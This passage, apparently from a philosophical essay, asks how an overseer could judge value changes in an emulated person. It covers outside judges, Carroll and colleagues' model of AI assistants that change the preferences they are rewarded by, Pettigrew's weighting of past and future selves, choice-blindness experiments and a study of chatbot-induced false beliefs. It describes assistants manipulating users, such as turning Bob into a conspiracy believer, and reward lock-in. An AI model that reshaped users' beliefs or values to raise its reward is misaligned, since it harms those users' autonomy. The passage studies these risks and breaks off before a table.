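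It helps to look at how people in the predicted future live instead of reading their opinions of it. One participant in the debate was fairly optimistic because people already look ahead in this way when they plan tomorrow and trust themselves to plan the day after. The participant also suggested deciding in advance which influences to welcome, instead of trying to spot every manipulative one. But much of the influence on people's views comes from argument and competition with others, and it is hard to say beforehand which of these influences to allow.

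Judges who fix their verdict before a change happens also can't learn from its results. This is a drawback when the question is about moral growth, because sometimes people see that their old standard was wrong only after seeing those results. A planter who predicted that freed slaves would be miserable, for example, might need to see them thriving before he recognized his mistake.

A sensible compromise is to set the standard early and use it to judge the evidence that comes in later. In January, the drinker's wife could write down what would count as an improvement, such as fewer rows and children who bring their friends home, and in December she could check the list. If she now says that rows don't matter because he is saved, the church has probably changed her as well. She should be free to revise the list, but she would have to give her reasons, and somebody who hasn't spent the year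 with the congregation could review them.

### Whether outsiders only apply the values of their time

A standard that the change hasn't touched may still be a bad one. In *The Value of Saintliness*, a later pair of lectures in the same book, James points out that a god who demanded blood sacrifices once seemed impressive because of that demand, but nobody would take such a god seriously now. We judge earlier religions by the standards of our own age, and our descendants will do the same to us. James says that even a critic who tries to be impartial is "too close to the struggle" not to take part in it. Experiments on what people regard as someone's "true self" raise a similar worry, that judges may simply approve of changes towards their own values.

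Contemporaries are especially likely to make this mistake about something new. George Fox, who founded the Quakers, once walked barefoot through Lichfield on market day, shouting woe to the bloody city. A panel of townspeople would readily have agreed that he had lost his mind. Yet the movement he started later became one of the first to campaign against slavery. James thought that people usually see a prophet first as a lonely madman, then as a heretic if others follow him, and that if the movement wins, its members persecute the next prophet.

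People judging long afterward can see more of the change's effects, but their judgment has the problems of hindsight, and their approval depends partly on which side won. If an extremist movement takes over a country and runs its schools for a century, later generations may well admire its first recruits.

James replies to the charge of prejudice that admitting one might be wrong is no reason to doubt everything. Someone who allows for an instrument's faults is better able to find the truth than someone who thinks it has none. Separating what outsiders observe from how they evaluate it also helps. The values of the age affect how much it matters that the drinker shouts at his children, but not whether he still does it.

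Another reply is to choose judges who disagree with each other. Suppose each of five judges is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If they all share the same prejudices and so are right or wrong together, the figure stays at 70%. An overseer would therefore learn more from agreement among a priest, an atheist, a conservative farmer and a socialist nurse than from agreement among four members of the same congregation.

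People who disagree on most things can still share a blind spot. An eighteenth-century panel of planters, merchants, bishops and freethinkers might have disagreed about religion and trade but agreed that there was nothing wrong with slavery. To correct that blind spot, the panel would have needed to include enslaved people. Requiring unanimity before a change counts as growth would also favour existing values, since new moral ideas usually start with a minority. Whoever picks the panel can influence its verdict, so the overseer shouldn't pick it alone, especially if the overseer also set the conditions that caused the change.

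### Verdicts that come too late

Edwards's test can't be completed until the end of a person's life, when the result is little use to anyone who had to decide whether to trust them. A judgment made after death can't protect a terrorist's victims or free a reformer from an asylum.

One answer is that others rarely need a final verdict. Edwards thought that Christians could judge their neighbours well enough for their own safety, and an overseer similarly has to decide what to rely on the imitation for this week. The overseer can begin with small tasks and extend trust as good conduct accumulates. How much to risk in the meantime depends on what would happen if the favourable view were wrong. The people of Lichfield could safely let Fox shout, but they couldn't safely have ignored a man with a barrel of gunpowder. Some American judges had to make such decisions before the outcome was known,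 when parents asked for control over adult children who had joined new religious movements.

Late verdicts can also help in assessing later cases. If most people who went through a programme were treating their families badly five years afterwards, that is useful evidence when assessing the next person who comes out of it delighted with how they have changed.

An imitation run at high speed might produce ten years of conduct in an afternoon, which is much better than waiting for a convert to grow old. But its effects on living people would take as long as ever to appear. If it advised a charity to close its clinics, outsiders would still have to wait to see what happened to the patients.

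### Verdicts on the three cases

*Case 1, the judge.* Outsiders would almost certainly call this corruption. Even people who think we owe far more to our families than to foreigners normally admit that a foreign child's hunger is bad. The overseer could use Smith's example to ask the imitation whether it would let a hundred million strangers die to save its little finger. If their suffering doesn't matter, it is hard to see why it should refuse. Because the imitation argues so well, the panel should write down its standards before meeting it. Members who change their minds after long conversations with it may have learned something or picked up the same fault, and the overseer would need help from people who hadn't talked with it to decide which.

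Case 2, the clerk, is probably growth, provided that the generosity lasts. James would say that the thirty miserable years are only the origin of the change and don't settle its value. Edwards would want to see a trial, because exhaustion may be sustaining the new conduct only temporarily. The overseer should let the imitation rest, give it something it would enjoy keeping, and see whether it still gives. People who receive its gifts shouldn't sit on the panel. They may be glad of the money, but as with Harman's teenage mother, that wouldn't make it right to have put the imitation through those years.

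In the engineer's case (*Case 3*), a mixed panel would probably approve of the reverence for living things and condemn the indifference to her family. The family's evidence matters most in judging the indifference, though they are too hurt to be the only judges. There is hardly any evidence yet about the reverence, since the imitation has only described its new values. It may be another George Fox, and the overseer could find out more by giving it a neglected garden to look after for a year. Like Williams's painter, it would still owe the family an explanation even if the garden flourished.

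## Whether any standpoint is neutral between the earlier and later self

When the judge and the imitation disagree about strangers, reflective endorsement uses the imitation's standard, continuity starts from the judge's, and outside judgment uses a third party's. An overseer would therefore want a rule that decides whose standard counts without presupposing any of them, as a coin toss can settle a dispute between people who agree only to accept the result.

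AI researchers have looked for such a rule because an assistant trained to give people what they want may also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem mathematically and compares eight rules, finding that each either allows influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be practical.

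### A model in which the person can change

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each step the system takes an action, receives a score (the "reward") and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action. The best policy, or plan for choosing actions, has the highest expected total score. The reward function, which assigns the scores, stays the same throughout.

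Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well. Their *dynamic reward* Markov decision process has five parts:

- *S* is the set of possible states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of the person's possible "cognitive states". Each one, θ, includes whatever affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the system.
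- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that the person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

A single action can therefore change both the world and the person who evaluates it. Each version of the person can also judge periods that another version lives through, as when a sober man has firm views about what his friends should let him do when he is drunk.

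A policy π is optimal for θ if it maximises the expected total of θ's scores over *H* steps, where *H* is called the horizon. The situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every θ that the person could reach. In symbols, there is no π that, for every θ in Θ, maximises

E_π[ Σ *R*_θ(*s*_t, *a*_t, *s*_t+1) ], summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1.

If such a policy exists, all the person's possible selves can agree on it; otherwise, somebody has to decide whose scores to use.

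It is realistic to assume that a system can change the person judging it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which conversations with a chatbot shifted people's moral judgments, and the shifts persisted 14 days later. That is long enough for the shifts to affect how people would rate the chatbot, though two weeks is too short to show that anyone acquired a lasting new standard.

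### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories puts him in an "influenced" state, in which he believes them, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state. Natural Bob scores each showing at −100 and each step of being left alone at 10. Influenced Bob scores a showing at +100 and being left alone at −100. Natural Bob wouldn't want to see the theories even if he came to believe them, and influenced Bob would want to see them even if he stopped believing them.

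Suppose that Bob starts in his natural state and there are three steps.

| Whose scores count | Total if the assistant never shows them | Total if it always shows them | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The initial self | 30 | −300 | Never |
| The final self | 30 | 300 | Always |
| Whichever self exists at each step | 30 | 100 | Always |

The initial self is natural Bob, who gives 10 to each step of being left alone and −100 to each showing of the theories. The final self depends on what the assistant does. If it leaves Bob alone, the final self is still natural Bob, who gives a total of 30. If it shows him the theories, the final self is influenced Bob, who gives +100 even to the first showing, which Bob hated at the time. When the final self judges, influencing Bob scores higher even with a single step, by 100 to 10.

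When each self scores its own step, natural Bob gives the first showing −100 and influenced Bob gives each later one +100. The total over *H* steps is −100 + 100(*H* − 1), or 100*H* − 200, compared with 10*H* for leaving him alone. Influence scores lower over two steps (0 against 20) but higher over three (100 against 30), and each further step adds 90 to its lead. Under this rule, an assistant Bob used briefly would be right to leave him alone, but one he kept for years would be right to influence him.

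Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases with two selves and an irreversible change. If the average score per step available after the change is higher than the best available without it, this rule favours the change over a long enough horizon.

Letting each self judge its own time is less fair than it sounds, because the assistant can affect which selves get to judge. The rule also adds up scores from different selves as if they used the same scale. Suppose a woman's calm self scores being left alone at 5 and being stirred up at 0, while her excitable self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves would prefer to be left alone. If she starts out calm, leaving her alone for three steps earns 15, while stirring her up twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The rule therefore favours stirring her up, which neither self wants. A convert who is more enthusiastic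 about everything could raise the total in the same way.

A defender might reply that −100 is too small a penalty for natural Bob to assign to years of false belief, and that perhaps the penalty should grow with the number of years. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and natural Bob could raise his again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, in which people misstate their preferences to get the result they want.

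### Reward lock-in

Judging by the initial self protects Bob from the assistant, but only because he starts in his natural state. If he already believed the conspiracy theories when the assistant learned what he wanted, it would keep showing them to him. If he then recovered and asked it to stop, the best policy by his initial standard would be to turn him back into a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, adapting a term for societies that get stuck with one set of values.

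Asking Bob again periodically may not help, since a believer will ask for more of the same. In a less dramatic example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of Charlie, who currently endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. If the chatbot keeps serving those preferences, it will encourage thoughts he might otherwise have come to question.

The initial standard can also favour changing someone. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life and score each further step of it at −10. By his initial standard, the assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would be miserable. An overseer who always defers to an imitation's saved state could make the same mistake.

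### The eight rules compared

The table lists all eight rules and what an assistant would do under each. Bob starts in his natural state, with more than two steps to go, and Derek starts as an ambitious man who hasn't yet written any poetry.

| Rule | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each step | Makes him a believer | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The last self | Makes him a believer | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
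| Initial reward | The first self | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the assistant | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each step, but the assistant may not alter how he would have changed anyway | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The current self, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
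| Privileged reward | One self chosen as the correct one | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could reach, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The natural shifts rule is meant to avoid lock-in by letting people mature. Its weakness is that its standard is whatever would have happened anyway. If a boy would naturally grow into his father's prejudices, then under the rule those prejudices become the standard for judging him, and an assistant that could have helped him out of them has no reason to do so.

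An assistant that looks only one step ahead won't invest in a long campaign to change someone, but some influence works immediately. Clickbait gets a click today, even though it leaves readers disillusioned later. A longer horizon would help there, because the assistant would take that disillusionment into account. But a longer horizon causes the harm in Bob's case, so no general advice about horizons fits both.

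The privileged rule works well if somebody has already picked the right self. Carroll and colleagues class Firth's ideal observer under this rule, and the outside judgment criterion belongs there too. But the overseer wanted a rule that would solve the problem of picking the right judge.

The table has no separate row for whether the process of change was legitimate. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express a preference about being influenced, but only indirectly, through the scores. They suggest extending it so that a person can also evaluate the change from one self to another. Elsa, for example, could then object to how the cult made her love jazz without objecting to jazz.

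More recent technical work can also favor one self over the other without presenting this as a moral choice. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method for training systems on drifting preferences that gives exponentially less weight to older data. This limits how far the system lags behind current preferences, whereas a standard training method gets worse as preferences change. Discounting older data is sensible when someone's taste in films has changed, but after a conversion it favors the convert's values over those of the earlier self.

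### Giving every self a veto

ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) is the most serious attempt at neutrality among the eight. A policy passes only if every self the person could become scores it at least as high as doing nothing. The assistant then picks a passing policy that can't be made better for one self without becoming worse for another.

The earlier and later selves sometimes agree on enough to guide a choice. Suppose someone is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck self and both possible later selves would agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore encourage either career without deciding which self is right, even though doing so will change the person.

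For Bob and Derek, however, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing passes by definition, and that the rule would probably often recommend it in real settings. They conclude that alignment is underdetermined until somebody makes assumptions about which preferences should count. Their own endorsement constraint depends on such an assumption, since it uses the person's final preferences as the standard.

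Doing nothing isn't neutral in Bob's case either. It returns him to his natural state, which influenced Bob rates at −100 at every step, so from his point of view an assistant that does nothing is deconverting him. An overseer has a similar difficulty. Letting the imitation run, pausing it and restoring the saved state each favour somebody, and none of them is obviously "doing nothing".

Giving every reachable self a veto is also far too generous, because the reachable selves include ones that only brainwashing could produce. If an assistant could turn a kind woman into someone who hates her neighbours, that hypothetical self could veto the assistant helping her become kinder.

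### Weighting past, present and future selves

One could average the values of the different selves instead of choosing one self or giving them all a veto. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) treats a person as a group made up of their selves at different times. Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. L. A. Paul doubts that people can make such choices rationally in the ordinary way, but Pettigrew thinks they can, by using a weighted average of what their different selves value.

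One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She currently values directing her own work slightly less than conformity, and conservation would suit her current values better. But police work would probably make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Aneri now scores conservation at 10 and police work at 4, and that her future police self would score police work at 11. If she chose conservation, her values would stay the same and she would still score it at 10. Let *w* be the weight on her future self and 1 − *w* the weight on her present self. Police work then scores 4(1 − *w*) + 11*w*, or 4 + 7*w*, and beats conservation only if *w* is above 6/7, or about 0.86. Her choice therefore depends on what fixes the weights.

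Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires a single set of weights, but he gives reasons to prefer some. Drawing on Parfit's view of earlier and later selves, he argues that a self should count for more if its values are closer to one's present values. Aneri's police self would therefore count for less the more the job changed her values.

A different question is whether a person's past values still count. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people feel that he shouldn't call one, which seems to mean that his past values do count. Pettigrew argues instead that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them. Brenda, also an atheist, converts after standing for days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. On the way home, she is fatally injured in a car accident. She may call a priest because her new values are really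 hers.

Pettigrew does think that past selves can have a claim on us if we benefit from sacrifices they made. In his example, Blandine gave up time with her friends to practise music for years, and studied hard so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and came to care most about particle physics. Her studying earned her a university place, and Pettigrew thinks it reasonable for her to give some weight to what her past selves wanted. He compares her to Roshni, who considers her late grandmother's hopes when deciding about university, because her grandmother gave up a great deal to educate her.

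This is a reasonable way to make up one's own mind, and it fits how many people think about the past. But gratitude to a past self is no evidence that its values were better. A retired gangster may owe his comfortable house to his younger self's years of hard work, but that gives him no reason to go back to extortion.

Weighting by similarity isn't neutral either, because the judge measures similarity to their own present values. Suppose the judge rates the importance of strangers' suffering at 9 out of 10, the imitation rates it at 0, and each gives its own view a weight of 0.8 and the other's 0.2. They follow the same rule, but the judge's average is 7.2 and the imitation's is 1.8. Equal weights would give both 4.5, but then anyone who completely corrupted a person would get half of what they wanted.

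Carroll and colleagues raise two further problems. If a person reassesses the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can produce plans that the person later abandons. It is also unclear how to separate the weights from the values. Natural Bob's −100 may already reflect how little he thinks a happy conspiracy theorist's wishes should count, in which case weighting them down again would count the same opinion twice.

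Elsewhere, according to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew proposes a simpler test for judging a nudge, meaning an attempt to steer someone's choices. Cass Sunstein and Paul had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges themselves better off. Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgment, and requires the person to approve both before and after. This test would rule out the cult's recruitment of Elsa, but it would also rule out nudging most slave traders to reform.

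### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. When energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't welcome it.

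Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions work in the same way, so the two cases are mathematically identical. Yet many people who want the assistant to leave Bob alone will want the trainer to get Diana off the couch. (Some will find that paternalistic, and Carroll and colleagues take the worry seriously.) Anyone who holds both opinions has to reject every rule that depends only on the mathematical structure, because such a rule treats Bob and Diana alike.

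One objection is that the model omits whatever makes the two cases different, and that a better model would include it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but they doubt that anyone could get all the relevant information into the scores, partly because the methods for learning what people want also pick up their moods, mistakes and biases. They add that even perfectly accurate scores might be the same in both cases.

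They seem right about the scores, but an overseer can investigate many of the missing facts directly. The overseer can check whether the things Bob sees are true, whether Diana signed up for the trainer and can switch it off, and whether influenced Bob can still explain why he used to dislike conspiracy theories. These questions come from the process and continuity criteria, and the answers could distinguish Bob from Diana even though their scores can't.

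*Who's in Charge?* (2026) takes this approach to real conversations, looking for signs that chatbots are disempowering their users. Its criteria for distorted values exclude cases in which a user's values adjust naturally after a chatbot corrects a factual misunderstanding, or in which a chatbot helps someone put into words a value they already held. They also exclude cases in which users keep a critical distance and reach their own conclusions, or feel regret unrelated to the chatbot. But whoever applies the criteria still has to tell "genuine learning" from "inappropriate adoption", and will bring their own values to the harder cases.

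Even without a neutral standpoint, there can still be good reasons to favor one self over the other. Natural and influenced Bob may both think it bad to believe falsehoods, and if so, both have reason to accept evidence against a particular conspiracy theory. Charles Taylor's account of correcting a fault works this way. The judge and the imitation are a harder case because they may agree on every fact about famine. If neither accepts any premise that the other could use to change its mind, the overseer will have to rely on its own view of whether strangers matter, and should admit this.

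## Experiments on judging value change in oneself and others

If an overseer has to fall back on its own view of whether strangers matter, it would help to know what such views depend on, and what the changed person's approval depends on. Psychologists can't convert people in a laboratory, but they can secretly alter someone's answer on a survey, or describe the same kind of change to judges with different politics. Such experiments can show whether a judge's verdict depends on anything besides the values they hold when asked.

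### Arguing for the opposite answer

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 people walking through a park in Sweden and asked them to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

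Participants rated their agreement with statements on a trick clipboard. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper attached to the first page. When participants folded that page over, the slip stuck to the back of the board, revealing statements with the opposite meaning next to their original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that mass surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

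Participants noticed just under half of the reversed answers, even counting those they reported only afterwards. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

They cared about at least some of these issues. The trick moved the average uncorrected answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and they did not correct nearly a third of the reversed answers that had been at the ends of the scale. People were more likely to catch a reversal if their original rating was more extreme, but those who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no more likely to do so than anyone else.

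The quality of the arguments is the most worrying finding for reflective endorsement. Three raters read transcripts without knowing the original answers and estimated how strongly each speaker agreed with the statement. Their estimates matched the reversed ratings (correlation 0.71) at least as well as the genuine ones (0.59). A good defence of a value may therefore be weak evidence that the speaker held it five minutes earlier.

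Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, compare two readings of such results. Participants may be wrong about what they chose, or they may have changed their minds without knowing it, so that their arguments express what they now think. If the second reading is correct, the participants are more sincere, but their approval is no better as evidence, because they don't know that a slip of paper caused their present view.

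### A week later

Hall and colleagues revealed the trick straight afterwards, so nobody could tell whether the new opinions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether such changes last in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They asked 140 people, recruited on a Swedish university campus, to rate political statements on a tablet from 0 to 100. The tablet then showed four of the answers again, after moving two of them to the other side of the midpoint. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected 48% of the altered ones. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

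The table gives the share of answers on the opposite side of the midpoint from the participant's first answer.

| What happened to the answer | A few minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet altered it and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| The tablet altered it and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| The tablet left it alone | 11% | 12% |

The 41% figure exaggerates the trick's effect. Participants were less confident to begin with about the answers they failed to correct (56 out of 100, against 70 for those they corrected), and weakly held opinions may change anyway. A fairer comparison includes all the altered answers, whether or not participants corrected them, because the tablet picked them at random. After a week, about 26% of those were on the opposite side, compared with 12% of the unaltered answers. The lasting effect was modest. The average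 altered answer had moved about 5 points towards the false one, down from about 13 points on the first day.

Explaining an answer made the shift larger. Half of the participants only confirmed what the tablet showed, while the other half also gave their reasons. Among the altered answers that participants accepted, giving reasons added nearly 10 points to an initial shift of about 17. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern. People who did well on short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer corrected more of the alterations, but politically involved people did not.

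This complicates the tougher test of endorsement suggested earlier, in which critics put their best objections to the changed person. Defending a new value may strengthen a person's commitment to it, so someone could pass the test and be more committed than before without having learned anything in the value's favour. An overseer should at least record how firmly an imitation holds its view before the questioning starts, and could also ask it to argue the other side.

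Choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched, also occurs with religious opinions. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) report three studies in which participants answered questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good. Many then endorsed and justified the reverse of what they had said. Their religious attitudes later shifted toward the switched answers by more than one standard deviation, a large effect. Believers were as likely as atheists to notice the switch. Still, accepting a switched answer about the afterlife doesn't involve joining a church or changing anything else in one's life.

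### Whether people really miss the switch

The share of altered answers that people notice varies a great deal between experiments. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered voters' survey answers during a Swedish election campaign, and the voters detected no more than 22% of the changes. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of the alterations in one experiment, which used a magic trick with a paper survey, and 41% in another, which used a less magical procedure. Perhaps people assume that answers on paper must be their own because paper answers don't normally change, whereas they know that computers make errors. If so, accepting an altered answer is more reasonable than it looks, because people can normally trust their own handwriting.

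*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) raises the more basic objection that people may notice the switch and say nothing. In its two experiments, 64 participants chose one picture from each pair of photographs or faces. The computer sometimes then showed them the picture they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened on switched trials whether or not the participant reported anything, and after the experiment participants identified switches they hadn't mentioned at the time. They may have kept quiet out of politeness, or because they didn't much care which picture they got.

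This is a good reason to distrust any exact figure for how many people are "blind" to a switch. It is less clear what it implies about moral opinions, since preferring one photograph to another commits nobody to anything. Some of the pupil comparisons also rest on very few people, with only eleven in one group. And a wider pupil doesn't prove that someone consciously noticed. When Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altered political answers in Argentina, participants were less confident in the altered answers even when they hadn't detected the change. Part of the mind may register that something is off while the person carries on explaining. (Unlike the Swedish election study, the Argentine one found no change in how people meant to vote.)

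Politeness also doesn't easily explain why some participants in Strandberg and colleagues' study were still on the new side a week later. Participants who had noticed the switch and played along could have returned to their real opinions on the later paper surveys. Many of those who stayed on the new side had probably either missed the switch or persuaded themselves while being polite. In both cases they came to hold an opinion because a tablet had shown it as their own.

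### Trained reasoners and sudden insight

Experiments on professional philosophers suggest that twenty subjective years of practising moral argument may not protect the imitation of the judge from such tricks. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which philosophers read a set of moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second study, published in 2015, they made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. Neither this nor expertise on the issue in question reduced the effect.

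An order effect is much smaller than the judge's change, because it shifts a verdict on a hard dilemma without changing a person's basic values. But it shows one way a long chain of careful reasoning could go wrong. If the order of cases influences which principle a philosopher accepts, and that principle then influences the next verdict, the order of a few early cases could greatly affect the philosopher's views after twenty years of study. Each step would still seem reasonable to the philosopher. The overseer could check for this by giving a second copy the same books in a different order, which nobody can do with a human philosopher.

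The engineer's imitation is suddenly convinced and says only that it has "seen what matters". People tend to trust such flashes of insight. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues tested whether a feeling of insight about one thing can make people more likely to believe another. In 2020 they asked 300 people to rate how true statements were, some of which contained a scrambled word. Solving the scrambled word made people rate the whole statement as truer, even when it was false, and the effect was strongest when the solution came with an "aha" feeling. The same effect appeared in later work with broad claims about life, such as the claim that people's core qualities are fixed.

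The participants had made a real discovery, but only about how a word was spelled. Similarly, during the engineer's hour, the imitation may have realised something true, such as how intricate a living cell is, and the feeling of discovery may have spread to the much larger claim that its family no longer matters. The experiments don't show that this happens in religious or moral awakenings, where the feeling is stronger and lasts longer than in a word puzzle. Laukkonen and colleagues also acknowledge that insights usually accompany correct ideas, so the feeling is some evidence of truth. But the engineer's imitation can't tell from the feeling which of its new beliefs produced it.

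### Regret after conversations with a chatbot

Laboratory tricks are artificial, so it helps to study people whose opinions shifted in ordinary life. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of disempowerment by chatbots, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it in one week of December 2025. In most cases a transcript could show only a risk of disempowerment, such as a chatbot confirming a user's suspicions. In a few, the user's messages showed that the disempowerment had actually happened.

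The classifier found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in about 0.048% of the conversations, or roughly 720 of them. In about 0.018%, or 270, it found signs that users had acted against their own values. These two groups felt very differently about what had happened:

- Some users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, for example that intelligence agencies were watching them. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, yet most went on believing and expressed no regret.
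- Others had sent messages that the chatbot drafted for them, often to a partner or a former partner. Many regretted it immediately, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

A likely explanation is that other people responded to the second group. An insulted partner soon replies or blocks the sender, but someone who believes that intelligence agencies are watching gets no message saying they aren't. If so, whether people regret a change depends less on how bad it was than on whether something outside their own head contradicts it. An imitation that works alone would get very few such contradictions.

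Users' ratings fit the same pattern. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, users gave more approval than average to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs, and much less to those in which they had acted against their values. The method partly accounts for both results, though. The classifier counted expressions of regret as a sign that someone had acted against their values, and people who regret a conversation naturally rate it badly. Similarly, a user who writes "you've opened my eyes" shows both that they have adopted a belief and that they are pleased.

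The study provides little evidence about changes in values. In the December sample, the classifier found no case in which a user had clearly made a value judgment that wasn't their own, although users often asked the chatbot for moral verdicts and rarely disputed them. Such cases may be rare, but the method depends on the user recognising the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation. It would therefore miss users who approved of a shift in their values, including those who came to regret it a month later.

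### Crediting good changes to the true self

Outsiders don't have these problems, since nobody has altered their answers or flattered them, but they judge by their own values. In 2014 the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe published experiments on the "true self", the deepest and most essential part of a person. They found that people attribute a change to the true self mainly when they think the change is good.

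Their samples were fairly small, with 130 people in one study and 201 in another. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans and fixed their predictions and methods in advance. Participants read twelve short descriptions of people whose behavior had changed. Four had changed for the better, for example by giving up alcohol, four for the worse, and four in a neutral way, such as coming to prefer a different kind of computer.

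Participants then said whether each change came from the person's true self, from the "surface self" (things learned from society or other people), or from neither. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the four bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. They also rated how true each person was now being to their deepest self, on a nine-point scale. The average rating was 6.81 for people who had improved and 5.23 for people who had got worse.

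Whether a change is an improvement depends partly on who judges it, so the other study used changes that divide Americans politically. In the conservative direction, one person went from atheism to religion and another from promiscuity to monogamy. In the liberal direction, a sexist became an egalitarian and a greedy person became generous. Participants rated, again out of nine, how far each person's true self had emerged.

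| Who judged | Changes in a conservative direction | Changes in a liberal direction |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 4.89 | 6.11 |
| 218 conservatives | 6.63 | 5.57 |

Both groups read the same descriptions, so the differences between them can't come from the facts of the case. The political effect was also much larger than in the original study. This is a problem for an overseer who hopes to use outside judgment and continuity as two independent checks. If a panel says that an imitation's change is for the better and that it fits who the original person really was, the second opinion may largely follow from the first and so add little independent evidence.

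Kevin Tobia found something similar in 2015 when he asked about identity. His story resembled the case of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway foreman whose character reportedly worsened after an iron rod went through his head. Some participants read about a kind man who became cruel after such an accident, and others about a cruel man who became kind. The change was about as large in both versions, but participants were more inclined to say that the man was no longer the same person when he had got worse. So relatives who say of a convert that "he isn't himself any more" may be reporting a break in his character or just saying that they dislike the change.

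The two political groups disagreed more about conservative changes, where their averages were 1.74 points apart, than about liberal ones, where they were 0.54 apart. Presumably many conservatives also think it is good for a greedy person to become generous. This supports the earlier suggestion of a mixed panel, because the members' verdicts should be closer where their values overlap. Both groups would probably approve of the change in the imitation of the clerk, which went from tight-fisted to generous.

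These studies also leave much room for influences other than the judge's own values. For four of the eight bad changes, more people chose the true self than the surface self, so participants didn't simply deny that anyone could be bad deep down. Some told Lee and Feldman that the abrupt changes were confusing and that they wanted to know the person's motives. A family that has watched a convert for years knows far more about the person than participants could learn from one sentence. That knowledge would give the family something besides their values to judge by, though nobody has shown that it would cancel the effect of those values.

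### Earlier and later wishes

Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser disagreed about whether others should follow a dementia patient's earlier wishes or later ones. Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, put the question to 1,445 Americans, nearly all aged 50 or under. Each participant considered a story about themselves, their best friend or a stranger called Robin. The story began in the present, with that person's view on whether they would want treatment for a curable illness that would otherwise kill them, if they had already lost much of their mental ability. Participants gave their own view or predicted their friend's, and the researchers assigned Robin's at random.

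Next, participants watched a thirty-second time-lapse film of nature to suggest the passing of years. They then read that the person was now in their seventies, had Alzheimer's disease and the second illness, and wanted the opposite of before. The table shows how many participants followed the later wish.

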